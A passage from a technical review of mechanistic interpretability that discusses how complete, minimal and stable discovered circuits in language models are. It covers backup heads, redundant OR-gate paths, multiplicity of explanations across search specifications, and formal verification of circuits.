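Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. Dropout can't be the full explanation, because *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes the same kind of compensation in models trained without it. When the experimenters ablated one attention layer, another layer compensated.

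Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured how common self-repair is on general text. A head's direct effect is the amount its output adds to the logit of the correct next token. If ablating a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has repaired the other 0.3. They found self-repair across several model families and sizes, especially among heads in later layers. The repair was usually partial and varied greatly between tokens, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

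Some of this repair happens without a backup component. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of it to LayerNorm, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Ablating a head tends to shrink the stream, so the division amplifies what the other components have written. A surprisingly small drop after an ablation therefore doesn't prove that the search missed a component.

In the indirect object task, though, the backup heads are real. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) zeroed the three name movers in GPT-2 Small and measured how much each group of heads then contributed to the logit difference.

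| Heads | Contribution before | Contribution after |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| 8 known backups | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |

The model's logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. The known backups supplied about half of the compensation, and heads outside that group supplied the rest. Part of the rest came from the negative name movers, which suppress the right answer less once the name movers are removed, as Wang and colleagues had noticed. When Gong and colleagues held the LayerNorm divisors fixed, the known backups kept about 80% of their growth in importance, so rescaling doesn't account for most of that growth.

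CoAx, a method for finding backups, ablates each candidate head twice, once in the intact model and once with the name movers already removed, and ranks the heads by how much larger the effect is the second time. Some comparison of this kind is provably necessary. A perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component both do nothing in the intact model, so in some cases no score computed for each component in that model alone can separate them. CoAx ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model.

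Gong and colleagues also calculated an incompleteness score for one choice of *K*, the three name movers. It was 0.47 for a circuit without backups, 0.30 for the published circuit, and 0.24 for the circuit without backups plus CoAx's eight top-ranked heads. Only four of those eight were among the known backups, which is further evidence that the published list is incomplete. But the score doesn't show which heads are right. A cruder selection, of heads with large effects after the name movers' removal, scored even better at 0.18, even though ablating those heads changed the model's output quite differently from ablating the known backups.

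### AND, OR and ADDER gates

The usual search methods miss one of two redundant paths because of the direction in which they patch. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) analyse this by treating a circuit as a combination of three kinds of gate. They built each gate in a toy transformer in which two heads feed a single unit. Each head outputs 1 when it is on, except for one head in the ADDER gate, which outputs 1.5. The gates behave as follows, where *x* is the sum of the heads' outputs.

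| Gate | Unit's output | Both heads on | One head on | Neither on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | max(0, *x* − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER | max(0, *x*) | 2.5 | 1 or 1.5 | 0 |

If both heads feeding a gate are on, noising one of them does not change the output of an OR gate, because the other is still on. Denoising one head when both are off does not change the output of an AND gate, which needs both. The output of an ADDER gate changes in either case.

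Noising searches differ in how much of an OR gate they lose. ACDC still keeps one of the two inputs, whichever it tests last. Attribution patching estimates the effect of each edge with all the other edges intact. At *x* = 2 the OR gate's output is flat, so its gradient is zero and attribution patching keeps neither input. The resulting circuit can then lack the function altogether and lose faithfulness as well as completeness.

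Chen and colleagues recommend searching with both noising and denoising. Edges found only by noising belong to AND gates, those found only by denoising belong to OR gates, and those found by both belong to ADDER gates. The two searches have to return circuits of about the same size, because otherwise the larger circuit's extra ADDER edges will be mistaken for AND or OR edges.

They tried this with three search methods on three tasks in GPT-2 Small, at sizes from 100 to 5,000 edges. Removing a combined circuit damaged the model more than removing a noising circuit with the same number of edges. The combined circuits also varied less across random seeds, which is expected if part of the usual variation comes from an arbitrary choice between OR inputs. In the indirect object task, the inputs to an OR gate nearly always came from heads with the same function, and the inputs to an AND gate from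 heads with different functions. This is good evidence that the gates correspond to something in the model, since the search had no information about what the heads do.

The combined circuits were about as faithful as the noising ones, which Chen and colleagues concede makes it hard to show that the combined circuits are better. The similar scores count little against the combined circuits, because a faithfulness score cannot detect a redundant path. Dormant backups are a more serious limitation. Both inputs to the toy OR gate are on in the clean run, so denoising has a useful signal to restore. A backup that is inactive in the clean run provides no such signal, so searching in both directions would still miss it.

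### Testing the rest of the model

A test that needs much less computation is to ablate the whole circuit and measure how well the rest of the model does the task. This checks Wang and colleagues' criterion for a single subset, *K* = *C*. With all its components removed, the circuit scores about zero, so the incompleteness score is roughly the score of the rest of the model.

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, prefer this test because they consider randomly sampled subsets unreliable. Their search method, DiscoGP, includes the test in its objective. It learns which weights and edges to keep so that the circuit is small and accurate, while the complement performs at chance. They measured the accuracy of circuits and complements on several tasks, including one in which GPT-2 Small must continue "Many girls insulted" with "themselves" rather than "herself".

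| Task | Method | Circuit's accuracy | Complement's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | ACDC | 51.6% | 50.6% |
| Indirect object | DiscoGP | 100% | 49.2% |
| Agreement | ACDC | 85.2% | 54.6% |
| Agreement | DiscoGP | 98.0% | 26.0% |

Both tasks are choices between two words, so guessing would score 50%. On the indirect object task, removing ACDC's circuit disables the model, yet the circuit can't do the task by itself. It would have passed if only its complement had been tested. ACDC normally resamples activations, but Yu and colleagues replaced them with zeros, which is harsher on its circuits. The complement of DiscoGP's agreement circuit scores 26%, well below guessing. The rest of the network may still carry information about the answer and use it to pick the wrong word, in which case low accuracy doesn't mean that nothing relevant is left.

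The complement test does not detect missing inputs to an AND gate. Removing any one input disables the gate, so a circuit can pass the test by containing a single indispensable step.

Punzo and colleagues went a little further with their animacy circuits, deleting each one from the graph and running the same search on what remained. In all four models, the faithfulness of the new circuits stayed near zero, and they conclude that there is no strong, compact backup that their method could find. They add that a backup might be findable only with a different objective or different prompts, or might be spread over many more edges. It might also depend on an early step that they had deleted along with the original circuit.

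### Three statistical tests

Shi and colleagues turned these ideals into three hypothesis tests. Each has a null hypothesis, a default assumption that the data may refute. They chose the null hypotheses so that an ideal circuit satisfies all three.

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit outperforms the model between 40% and 60% of the time.
- Independence: the complement's performance is statistically unrelated to the full model's. This test could detect a complement that was reliably wrong.
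- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit changes its performance more than removing an irrelevant edge would, in over 90% of comparisons. The irrelevant edges come from random paths that Shi and colleagues add to the circuit for this purpose.

They applied the tests to six circuits. Two belong to transformers compiled from known programs, one for reversing a sequence and one for computing the proportion of a certain token. The other four are published circuits from trained transformers. Two of these are the indirect object and greater-than circuits in GPT-2 Small. The other two, from much smaller models, are an induction circuit, which continues a repeated pattern, and a docstring circuit, which predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation.

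| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence reversal (compiled) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Token proportion (compiled) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Failing a test is more informative than passing it, because a circuit passes when the data don't refute the null hypothesis, and that is more likely with a small sample. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often flawed circuits pass their equivalence and independence tests. The equivalence test also counts only how often the circuit outperforms the model, so a circuit with large errors in both directions could pass, while one that was always slightly worse than the model would fail.

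Failing all three tests doesn't make a circuit worthless, since the indirect object and greater-than circuits were still significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. Oddly, ablating either circuit with resampled activations did more damage than ablating the entire model. This effect disappeared when Shi and colleagues used zeros instead, so the result of a complement test can depend heavily on the ablation method.

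The indirect object circuit failed Shi and colleagues' minimality test, which seems to contradict Wang and colleagues' finding that every head in it was needed. Part of the explanation is that Shi and colleagues tested edges rather than heads, and could remove about 20% of them without much effect (about 50% for the greater-than circuit). But the two groups also defined "needed" differently. Shi and colleagues remove one edge at a time from an otherwise intact circuit. In the OR case, removing one edge changes nothing, so a circuit that correctly includes both paths must fail. Pruning a circuit until it passes this test therefore deletes the redundant parts that completeness requires.

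### Too many subsets to test

One objection to the completeness criterion is that nobody can check it in full. Even the 26 heads of the indirect object circuit have about 67 million subsets, and testing each one means running both the circuit and the full model with those heads knocked out. Researchers can test every subset only for very small groups of components, such as a few neurons. A guarantee for larger groups has to come from formal verification.

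Every practical test therefore checks only some of the possible combinations of components. Random sampling will probably miss a rare combination of heads that matters, and ablating whole classes of heads covers only the functions somebody has already labelled. CoAx takes little compute, since the number of runs is proportional to the number of candidates, but the researcher has to specify in advance which components to remove first. A greedy search looks for the worst case but may miss it.

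The objection shows that testing subsets cannot prove a large circuit complete. The criterion is still useful for finding errors, because a single subset that fails the test shows that the circuit is incomplete. The greedy search found such a subset for the indirect object circuit after two less demanding methods had suggested that nothing was missing. If researchers report which subsets they tested and how they chose them, readers can roughly judge how thorough the search for failures was.

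### Do the definitions capture the ideas?

A different criticism is that the formal criteria don't always match their names. Niels and Iván point out in *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* that the completeness criterion includes faithfulness as a special case, when *K* is empty. An unfaithful circuit is therefore "incomplete", even if its only fault is that it contains too much.

In one example, a component A does the task perfectly and two others always output +1 and −1, which cancel out. The circuit made up of A and +1 gives wrong answers, so it counts as incomplete, and removing +1 makes it complete. The circuit with all three components counts as minimal because removing any one of them ruins the output, even though A alone does just as well. If the analyst draws +1 and −1 as a single node, the circuit no longer counts as minimal, because that node can be removed without loss.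 Niels and Iván suggest calculating minimality for sets of components instead of single ones. That would fix the example, but it would also bring back the problem of too many subsets.

They also question whether a circuit should have to include backups, and think there are arguments on both sides. In the OR case the requirement seems obvious, because both paths are working all the time and an account that mentions only one is wrong about the intact model. But a dormant backup does nothing until something else breaks, so a description of how the model normally produces the behaviour can leave it out and still be true.

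Whether the omission matters depends on the claim. A developer who wants to remove a dangerous ability by disabling its circuit needs to know about every backup, even those that normally contribute little. A researcher who only wants to explain the model's ordinary output can ignore a backup that is truly dormant, but few may be. In Gong and colleagues' measurements, the eight backup name movers together contributed more than a fifth as much as the name movers before any ablation.

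## The view that a discovered circuit is one of many possible answers

Testing a circuit for omissions assumes that a single circuit is behind the behaviour, which some researchers doubt. In their view, a search produces an estimate that depends on which prompts the analyst sampled and on choices such as the ablation and the threshold, and several different circuits may pass every test equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should report explanations as they would any statistical estimate, with a measure of uncertainty, a comparison against a meaningful null model, and an analysis of whether the evidence could single out one explanation. The title refers to neuroscientists who put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found that a standard analysis picked out regions that seemed to respond. Interpretability methods,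 including circuit discovery, can likewise return plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

Circuits can vary because of estimation error or non-identifiability. Estimation error comes from limited data and approximate methods, so more prompts or better calculations reduce it. Non-identifiability would remain even with unlimited data, because several incompatible explanations fit everything the analyst measures. In causal methods such as ablation, it usually arises because the network contains several pathways that are each sufficient, as in the OR case.

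### Counting every explanation of a small network

The clearest evidence of non-identifiability comes from networks so small that a computer can try every possible circuit. According to a summary by Bayat Makou and colleagues, an earlier study led by Maxime Méloux trained small MLPs on Boolean functions (logical operations such as AND and XOR) and enumerated all the explanations that met the field's criteria. Researchers usually either find a circuit and then interpret it, or propose an algorithm and then look for where the network carries it out. In the study, neither approach gave a unique answer. Many circuits made no errors, a single circuit allowed several interpretations, and several algorithms passed the causal tests for the same network. The number of valid explanations grew dramatically with network size.

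A forum post that repeats part of this work, *how far can observation take us*, shows why the obvious ways to choose between subcircuits fail. Its network computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, with two hidden layers of two neurons each. Several subcircuits gave the right answer on all four possible inputs, and many of them did not contain one another. Choosing the smallest didn't leave a single answer, since some had the same number of edges in different places. Testing on harder inputs didn't either, because in a version of the network trained without noise, one subcircuit withstood noise better and another generalised better to inputs outside the normal range. All these tests compared only inputs and outputs, so interventions inside the network might still distinguish the candidates.

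### Two circuits for the indirect object task

A language model has far too many subgraphs to enumerate, but a search can look for alternatives deliberately. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* does this in GPT-2 Small with a modified version of DiscoGP. After finding one circuit, the search runs again with a penalty for reusing its edges. On the indirect object task, this produced circuit A, with 1,158 edges, and circuit B, with 1,289. They share 96 edges, about twice as many as two random selections of those sizes would. Each circuit answered every prompt correctly with the rest of the model set to zero, and removing either one reduced the model's accuracy to 46%, no better than guessing.

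The circuits differ from run to run even without the penalty. Twenty ordinary runs from different random starting points used 6,560 edges in total, and only 20 of those appeared in every run. ACDC was more consistent. When the experimenters shuffled the order in which it visited the heads in each layer, it kept 353 edges on average, and 174 edges appeared in every run.

The complement scores don't quite support the conclusion of *All Circuits Lead to Rome* that several mechanisms are present and active in the model's normal operation. Removing A leaves 93% of B's edges in place, yet the model can no longer do the task. If A and B were independent, B would still work. Either the 96 shared edges are crucial, or B works only when the rest of the network is switched off. In the second case, the optimiser has assembled a subnetwork that can do the task, but the intact model may not use it. Reliance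 on shared edges may also explain why Punzo and colleagues found no second animacy circuit.

Twenty penalised runs also had 11 edges in common. Those edges scored over 90% by themselves, and three of them together scored 86.7%. Removing any one of these three from the full model left its accuracy at 99.8% or more, but removing any two cut it to about 31%. An analyst who ablated edges one at a time would therefore have dismissed all three. When the experimenters barred the three edges, the search failed on the whole task but found good circuits for each of its two sentence patterns separately. Which edges look indispensable therefore depends on how broadly the analyst defines the task.

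### How much circuits vary between samples and settings

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the variation in a standard pipeline, starting with the effects of individual edges in GPT-2 Small. The standard deviation of an edge's exact effect across prompts was about half the mean. When the effects were estimated with attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Some of the variation therefore comes from the model itself, and the attribution patching approximation adds more.

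They then ran EAP-IG on 100 resampled datasets for each of three models and three tasks. Each dataset was a bootstrap sample, drawn at random from the original prompts with repeats allowed. They measured the overlap of two circuits by the Jaccard index, which divides the number of edges the circuits share by the number that appear in either:

*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|.

The circuits found from bootstrap samples had an average overlap of 0.561, which means two circuits of 100 edges would share about 72. The average was higher for newly generated datasets (0.790) and reworded prompts (0.799). A bootstrap sample leaves out about 37% of the original prompts, which probably explains some of the difference.

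Changing the method had larger effects. On the greater-than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two versions of EAP-IG returned circuits of 10 and 28 edges with only three edges in common. Both circuits gave a different answer from the full model on about 20% of prompts, so this measure can't be used to choose between them. The circuits for the indirect object task overlapped just as little, but they had at most 12 edges and gave a different answer from the model on at least 69% of prompts, so they are better described as failed searches than as rival explanations.

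Even the sign of an edge's effect can change from one sample to another. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) reports that 9.1% of GPT-2's edges on the indirect object task switched between helping and hurting across ten samples. The paper uses bootstrapping to filter out such edges before building the circuit.

Méloux and colleagues suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap under bootstrap resampling exceeds 0.8, though they stress that this threshold is tentative. They add that instability is consistent with non-identifiability but doesn't prove it. One result in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* suggests that some of the instability can be avoided by giving the search a more demanding target, which fewer circuits satisfy. When Edge Pruning, another search method, was scored only on the answer to the indirect object task, the lowest overlap among its circuits was 0.064.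 When the circuits had to match the model's whole output distribution, the lowest overlap was 0.340.

### All 4,096 subsets of twelve neurons

Researchers often show that a group of neurons matters by altering it and watching the model's answer change. For example, the interpretability company Goodfire removed 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B, which changed the model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) examines how much of such a group is necessary. Yavuz tested every subset of a group of twelve neurons, which was feasible because there are only 2¹² = 4,096.

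The questions took two steps to answer. For example, "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" requires a model to get from the film to Simba, and then from Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected twelve neurons and overwrote them with their values from a run on the first step alone (here, who the main character is). The model then usually ranked the intermediate answer, Simba in this example, above the final one. Overwriting twelve random neurons never had this effect.

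| Model | Questions flipped by all 12 neurons | Smallest subset that flips the answer | Flipped questions with two disjoint flipping subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 1–6 neurons (median 4) | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 1–8 neurons (median 2) | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 1–7 neurons (median 2) | 7 of 8 |

Disjoint subsets, which have no neuron in common, were more frequent when the model was less sure of its answer. They occurred in 13 of the 15 flipped questions with an initial logit difference below 4, and in 4 of the other 13. Yavuz chose that cut-off after seeing some of the data, but the pattern is plausible because the neurons' effects roughly add up. Suppose each of the twelve neurons lowers the logit difference by 0.5. If the difference starts at 2, any five neurons flip the answer, and the twelve contain many disjoint pairs of fives. If it starts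 at 4, flipping the answer takes nine neurons, and any two groups of nine must overlap. Disjoint flipping subsets may therefore be parts of one mechanism, each with enough effect to flip the answer, rather than separate mechanisms.

Yavuz's other experiment shows that a group of neurons can pass the usual controls without any sign that it carries the content of the question. Qwen3-0.6B had to choose between two cities in questions about capitals. Zeroing twelve selected neurons cut its logit difference by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The neurons' effects were close to additive, and the result held for rephrased and new questions. But when Yavuz replaced the neurons' values with those from questions about other capitals, the answer barely changed. Their activations were almost constant across questions, so zeroing them had removed a steady signal that the model relied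 on. Yavuz found no evidence that they held anything specific to Paris. Using values from other questions revealed this, which a control with random neurons could not have done.

These studies are small, with at most 11 two-step questions per model, and their claims about necessity hold only within the twelve neurons Yavuz had selected.

### What 15,840 analyses would report

To get a result from a search, an analyst must choose a method, an ablation, a metric, a threshold, a set of prompts and a level of detail. These choices make up the search's specification. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) ran the indirect object task in GPT-2 Small under 15,840 specifications, taking every setting from a published implementation. The preregistered plan had 18,480 specifications, but every run that used one of the seven search objectives crashed.

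Of the specifications that ran, 52.3% returned no circuit that satisfied the threshold rule. The rate depended heavily on the metric.

| Metric | Specifications that returned no circuit |
|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness (the effect of removing the circuit) | 0.3% |
| KL divergence | 63.0% |
| Logit difference | 67.9% |
| Sufficiency (how well the circuit does alone) | 77.9% |

An empty result from one of these searches is weak evidence about the model. For the same model and task, a search nearly always returned a circuit under one metric but did so less than a quarter of the time under another. Because searches failed more often under some metrics than others, comprehensiveness accounts for 52% of the remaining results instead of the planned 25%.

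The other 7,561 specifications produced 3,218 distinct circuits. The median overlap between two results was 4%, or about 15 shared edges for two circuits of the median size, 200 edges.

Mahale then checked whether a reader would notice the difference. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document their general logic, so Mahale wrote a program that turned each circuit into a short statement for such a document. The program described each circuit as mainly in the early, middle or late layers, and as sparse, moderate or distributed. The statements differed in 73.2% of pairs of specifications. The most common statement (41.1% of results) was that the behaviour depends on a distributed circuit in the early layers, followed by a sparse circuit in the late layers (28.5%).

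Much of this disagreement comes from differences in size, since the circuits had between 10 and 10,000 edges. Among circuits of equal size, the statements differed in 27.5% of pairs, compared with 42.3% for random sets of edges, which shows that the searches do find some real structure. Without the correction for size, the discovered circuits look less consistent than random ones (73.2% of pairs differ, against 67.7%), but only because large random sets touch every component and all get the same description. Even when Mahale compared circuits of equal size and dropped size from the statement, the claim about layers changed in 27.1% of pairs.

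Mahale proposes a rule for deciding when such a statement is fit to file with a regulator. Let π\* be the share of results that support the most common statement, and α the tolerance. The statement is "filable" if

π\* ≥ 1 − α.

A tolerance of 20% requires at least 80% of the results to agree, but only 41.1% did. No single choice explained the disagreement. Fixing the metric, the most influential choice, still left the statements different in 59.4% of pairs.

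The rule is practical because a regulator need not decide which specification is right. But π\* depends on which specifications count as defensible, and Mahale's include some that a careful analyst would reject. A third of the circuits have only ten edges, and the smallest circuits choose the right name about half the time, as guessing would. The rule also measures agreement rather than truth, so a vague enough statement would always pass, and so would an error common to every method. Mahale's figures come from one small model and one task. Mahale had registered a replication on another model, Pythia-160m, but had not run it when the paper appeared in August 2026.

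### Different circuits, one computation

The main reply to these findings is that circuits with different edges may carry out the same computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues hold this view of the 75 distinct circuits they extracted, which were largely interchangeable. Small differences in the data can change which redundant edges the search selects, so each run may return one of several equivalent circuits.

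If two circuits share a computation, each should work on the prompts that produced the other, and edges found in only one circuit should not help on its own prompts much more than on the rest. Their internal signals should also be interchangeable, so patching the residual stream from one kind of prompt into a run on another should make the model give the first prompt's answer. If the circuits compute different things, they should fail on each other's prompts, and the exchanged signals should not work. The tests also need a positive control to show that they would detect such a difference.

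Mahale rejects the reply for the indirect object circuits on different evidence, Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (*p*_observed − *p*_chance) / (1 − *p*_chance).

Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of prompts, but kappa was 0.015, so they agreed hardly more often than unrelated circuits with the same accuracy would. This does not settle whether the circuits use different mechanisms. The smallest circuits perform close to chance and may have no computation to share. The largest are right on about 95% of prompts, and two circuits with the same mechanism but unrelated occasional errors would also have a kappa near zero.

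The same arithmetic weakens one of Bayat Makou and colleagues' figures as evidence that circuits share a common computation. In all but their smallest model, pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 78–93% of examples. Two circuits that are each right 90% of the time would match on 82% of examples even if their errors were unrelated (0.9² + 0.1²). Transfer between prompts and the exchange of internal signals are better evidence, but Mahale's functional test compared only right and wrong answers.

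Even if the reply is correct, it defends only claims about what a model computes. The claim that a behaviour depends on the early layers is still unjustified if an equivalent circuit lies mostly in the late layers.

### One circuit, a shared core or the whole spread

A single circuit can support the claim that its edges suffice for the behaviour under a stated specification. That may be all a researcher needs, and it takes only one search. But the researcher has to know what other searches would have returned before calling it "the circuit" or saying where in the model the behaviour is located.

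One way to summarise several searches is to report the edges they share. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) prunes one attribution graph with several combinations of thresholds and scores each edge by the fraction of the pruned graphs that keep it. Edges in every pruned graph form the core, other edges in at least half of them are "contingent", and the rest count as noise. The cores were about 40 times smaller than the graph made by combining all the pruned graphs. Replacing the signals at every node in the combined graph with those from another prompt moved the output towards that prompt's answer. Replacing them only at the core's nodes moved the output 57% as far, compared with 20% for the same number of random nodes.

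The thresholds have to vary so that each pruned graph keeps something the others drop. If each setting is stricter than the last, the core is just the strictest graph. Parekh also varies only the pruning, so an edge with a perfect score might still disappear with different prompts or a different ablation.

Another weakness of a strict core is that adding runs can only shrink it. Suppose a behaviour depends on an OR gate and each search keeps one of the gate's two inputs at random. After twenty runs, the core will probably omit both inputs, even though every circuit included one. A similar loss occurred in Bayat Makou and colleagues' largest model, where the edges found under all five conditions recovered only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy, while those found under at least three recovered nearly all of it. A majority rule is therefore a safer way to define a core.

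Reporting the whole spread of results preserves the most information. This would include the typical overlap between circuits, how often each edge appears, the share of specifications that support the stated conclusion, and the number that returned nothing. Mahale adds that researchers should break these figures down by circuit size. Edge frequencies alone can mislead, because two edges that each appear in half of the circuits might always occur together, as steps in one path, or never, as substitutes for each other. Publishing the circuits themselves would let readers see which is the case.

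Repeating a search can take a lot of computing time. Bayat Makou and colleagues' extractions took about 736 GPU-hours on models of at most 1.4 billion parameters. Parekh's repeated pruning of one graph added just 5.5% to the time of a single run, but it measures only the uncertainty that comes from pruning. Any number of searches is still a sample, so they can't rule out a circuit that none of them found.

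## The view that only a proof supports a claim of completeness

A search tests only some of the possible inputs, however often a researcher repeats it, but the claim that "nothing else matters" is about all of them. Some researchers therefore conclude that a claim of completeness needs a proof covering every input in a stated range.

*Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) gives an example about a model's inputs, though the logic also applies to its internal components. A digit classifier reads sixteen blocks of an image, each with four possible values. Eleven blocks were enough to recover every prediction on 510 test images, but fifteen were needed to do so on all 4¹⁶ (about 4.3 billion) possible images. The classifier is a decision tree, which sorts the possible images into boxes with one prediction each, so Simas could compare the boxes instead of trying every image. It is less clear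 whether the four extra blocks matter in practice, since most of the 4.3 billion images would look nothing like digits.

### Asking a verifier about a circuit

Few networks can be divided up so neatly, so researchers use software called a verifier. It takes a network, a range of inputs and a forbidden kind of output, and checks whether any input in the range produces that output. The verifier calculates bounds on how much each layer's values can vary. If the bounds are too loose to give an answer, it splits the problem into cases and calculates bounds for each one. If time runs out, it returns "unknown".

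*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* applies a leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, to circuits. A verifier examines one network at a time, so the researchers join the full model and a copy of the circuit into a single network with a shared input. The forbidden output is a disagreement larger than a tolerance δ. If the verifier rules that out, then

|*f*_circuit(*z*) − *f*_model(*z*)| ≤ δ for every input *z* in the region,

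where *f* is the logit of the correct class and the complement stays fixed at zero.

A second guarantee covers the values that replace the complement's activations. The circuit processes one fixed image, while the complement's activations may take any values they could have on any image in a region. The verifier checks all these values at once, so researchers don't have to defend zero or the average as the right replacement.

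The search prunes components one by one, much as ACDC prunes edges, but accepts a removal only if the verifier certifies the remaining components. The researchers compared it with a version that checks each removal only on sample images. The table gives averages for the first guarantee.

| Task | Network | Circuit size, sampled / certified | Sampled circuits that hold across the region | Time, sampled / certified |
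|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 34 neurons | 12.6 / 15.8 | 19.2% | 0.3 s / 612 s |
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 16.5 / 19.2 | 46.5% | 0.2 s / 2,971 s |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 filters | 28.9 / 29.6 | 27.6% | 0.1 s / 991 s |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 8 filters | 5.8 / 6.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s / 180 s |

The certified circuits all hold across the region, but only because the search rejects any removal it can't certify. The more interesting results are that most sampled circuits fail and that a few extra components prevent this. But a circuit counts as failing if its logit drifts beyond the tolerance anywhere in the region, even if it still gives the right answer. When the researchers required only that the predicted digit keep half its lead over the runner-up, 73% of the sampled MNIST circuits passed.

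The regions are also tiny. Each circuit covers slight alterations of three images from one class (or, for TaxiNet, three images on which the model is accurate). In the MNIST experiment, no pixel could change by more than 0.01. At a limit of 0.05, the average certified circuit grew to 28.8 of the network's 34 neurons.

The guarantee about replacement values is weaker than it looks, because those values come from slightly altered versions of the same image, so the components outside the circuit keep nearly all the information they normally carry. If the region of allowed images shrank to a single image, those components would have exactly their normal values, and a circuit with no components would pass. In one run that combined both guarantees, the search returned an empty circuit, which the researchers excluded from their results. This kind of certificate shows that small disturbances outside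 the circuit don't matter, which is much weaker than showing that nothing outside it matters.

A circuit can also meet either guarantee while leaving out a redundant path. For example, the verifier will correctly certify a circuit that includes only one of the inputs to an OR gate.

### Four meanings of "minimal"

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* also separates four properties that researchers might mean when they call a circuit minimal. Its example is a network with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each 0 or 1, and six components:

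- *v*₁ computes *x*₂;
- *v*₂ and *v*₃ both compute *x*₁;
- *v*₄ and *v*₅ both compute *x*₁ XOR *x*₂;
- *v*₆ is always 0.

The output is the XOR of all six. The duplicates cancel, so the network computes *x*₂.

| Property | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some one component breaks the circuit | *v*₁ to *v*₅ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks it | *v*₁, *v*₂, *v*₃ |
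| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | *v*₂, *v*₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit works | *v*₁ |

The locally minimal circuit is three times as large as necessary, because *v*₂ and *v*₃ can be removed only together. A search that removes one component at a time will never find the smaller circuit, even with repeated passes.

A single pass is enough, however, to reach a subset-minimal circuit if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Ordinary ablation tests don't have this property, because adding a component that pushes against the right answer can make a faithful circuit unfaithful. The researchers prove that a test combining their two guarantees does have this property, provided that the region for replacement values contains the input region and that any mixture of attainable activations also counts as attainable.

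One way to search for the smallest circuit is to look for blocking sets, groups of components whose removal makes the model fail the test. Every faithful circuit must include at least one member of each blocking set, which puts a lower limit on its size. On the MNIST network, checking groups of up to three neurons took thousands of verifier calls per image and in some cases identified a circuit that was provably the smallest. Testing components in groups could also expose backup components that single removals miss.

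### Proofs that need an explanation

A verifier can certify a circuit without explaining what the circuit does. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) makes the explanation part of the proof. Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP blocks, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The head attends more strongly to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. A proof here is a calculation that guarantees a minimum for the model's accuracy, and the proof's length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations. For any part of the model that the explanation doesn't cover, the calculation substitutes the most harmful values possible, where an ordinary ablation would use zeros or averages.

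The models' true accuracy averages 99.92%. Three of the proofs compare as follows.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try all 16.8 million inputs | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Use part of the explanation | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The last proof is about 67 million times shorter than the first, and its guarantee is 30 percentage points lower. Gross and colleagues interpret such a gap as a sign of what the explanation misses. But trying every input leaves no gap and requires no understanding, so the gap is informative only between proofs of similar length. Gross and colleagues have some evidence for that narrower claim. Several of their proofs assume that the head's attention depends only on the size of the number attended to. The guarantees were tighter for models that fit this assumption more closely, although in the clearest case the fit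 explained only 41% of the variation in tightness.

Part of the gap comes from the mathematics. Without an algebraic trick for handling errors that cancel, the last proof guarantees only 34.9% for about the same number of operations. Suppose one part of a model adds 5 to a score when a number is large and subtracts 5 when it is small, and another part does the opposite. The total is always zero, but bounding each part separately gives a worst case of −10. Using the trick requires some knowledge of which parts vary with what, and it doesn't always help. When Gross and colleagues approximated several matrices separately, the bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the guarantee became worthless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why small errors in a network don't accumulate.

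*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation for accuracy and simplicity, however researchers arrived at it. A short proof with a high guarantee would be strong evidence for an explanation. A low guarantee is harder to interpret, because the explanation may be wrong or the bound may be loose.

### Certified Circuits

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) seek a different guarantee, that the search would return the same circuit if the dataset were slightly different. Their method works with any search algorithm.

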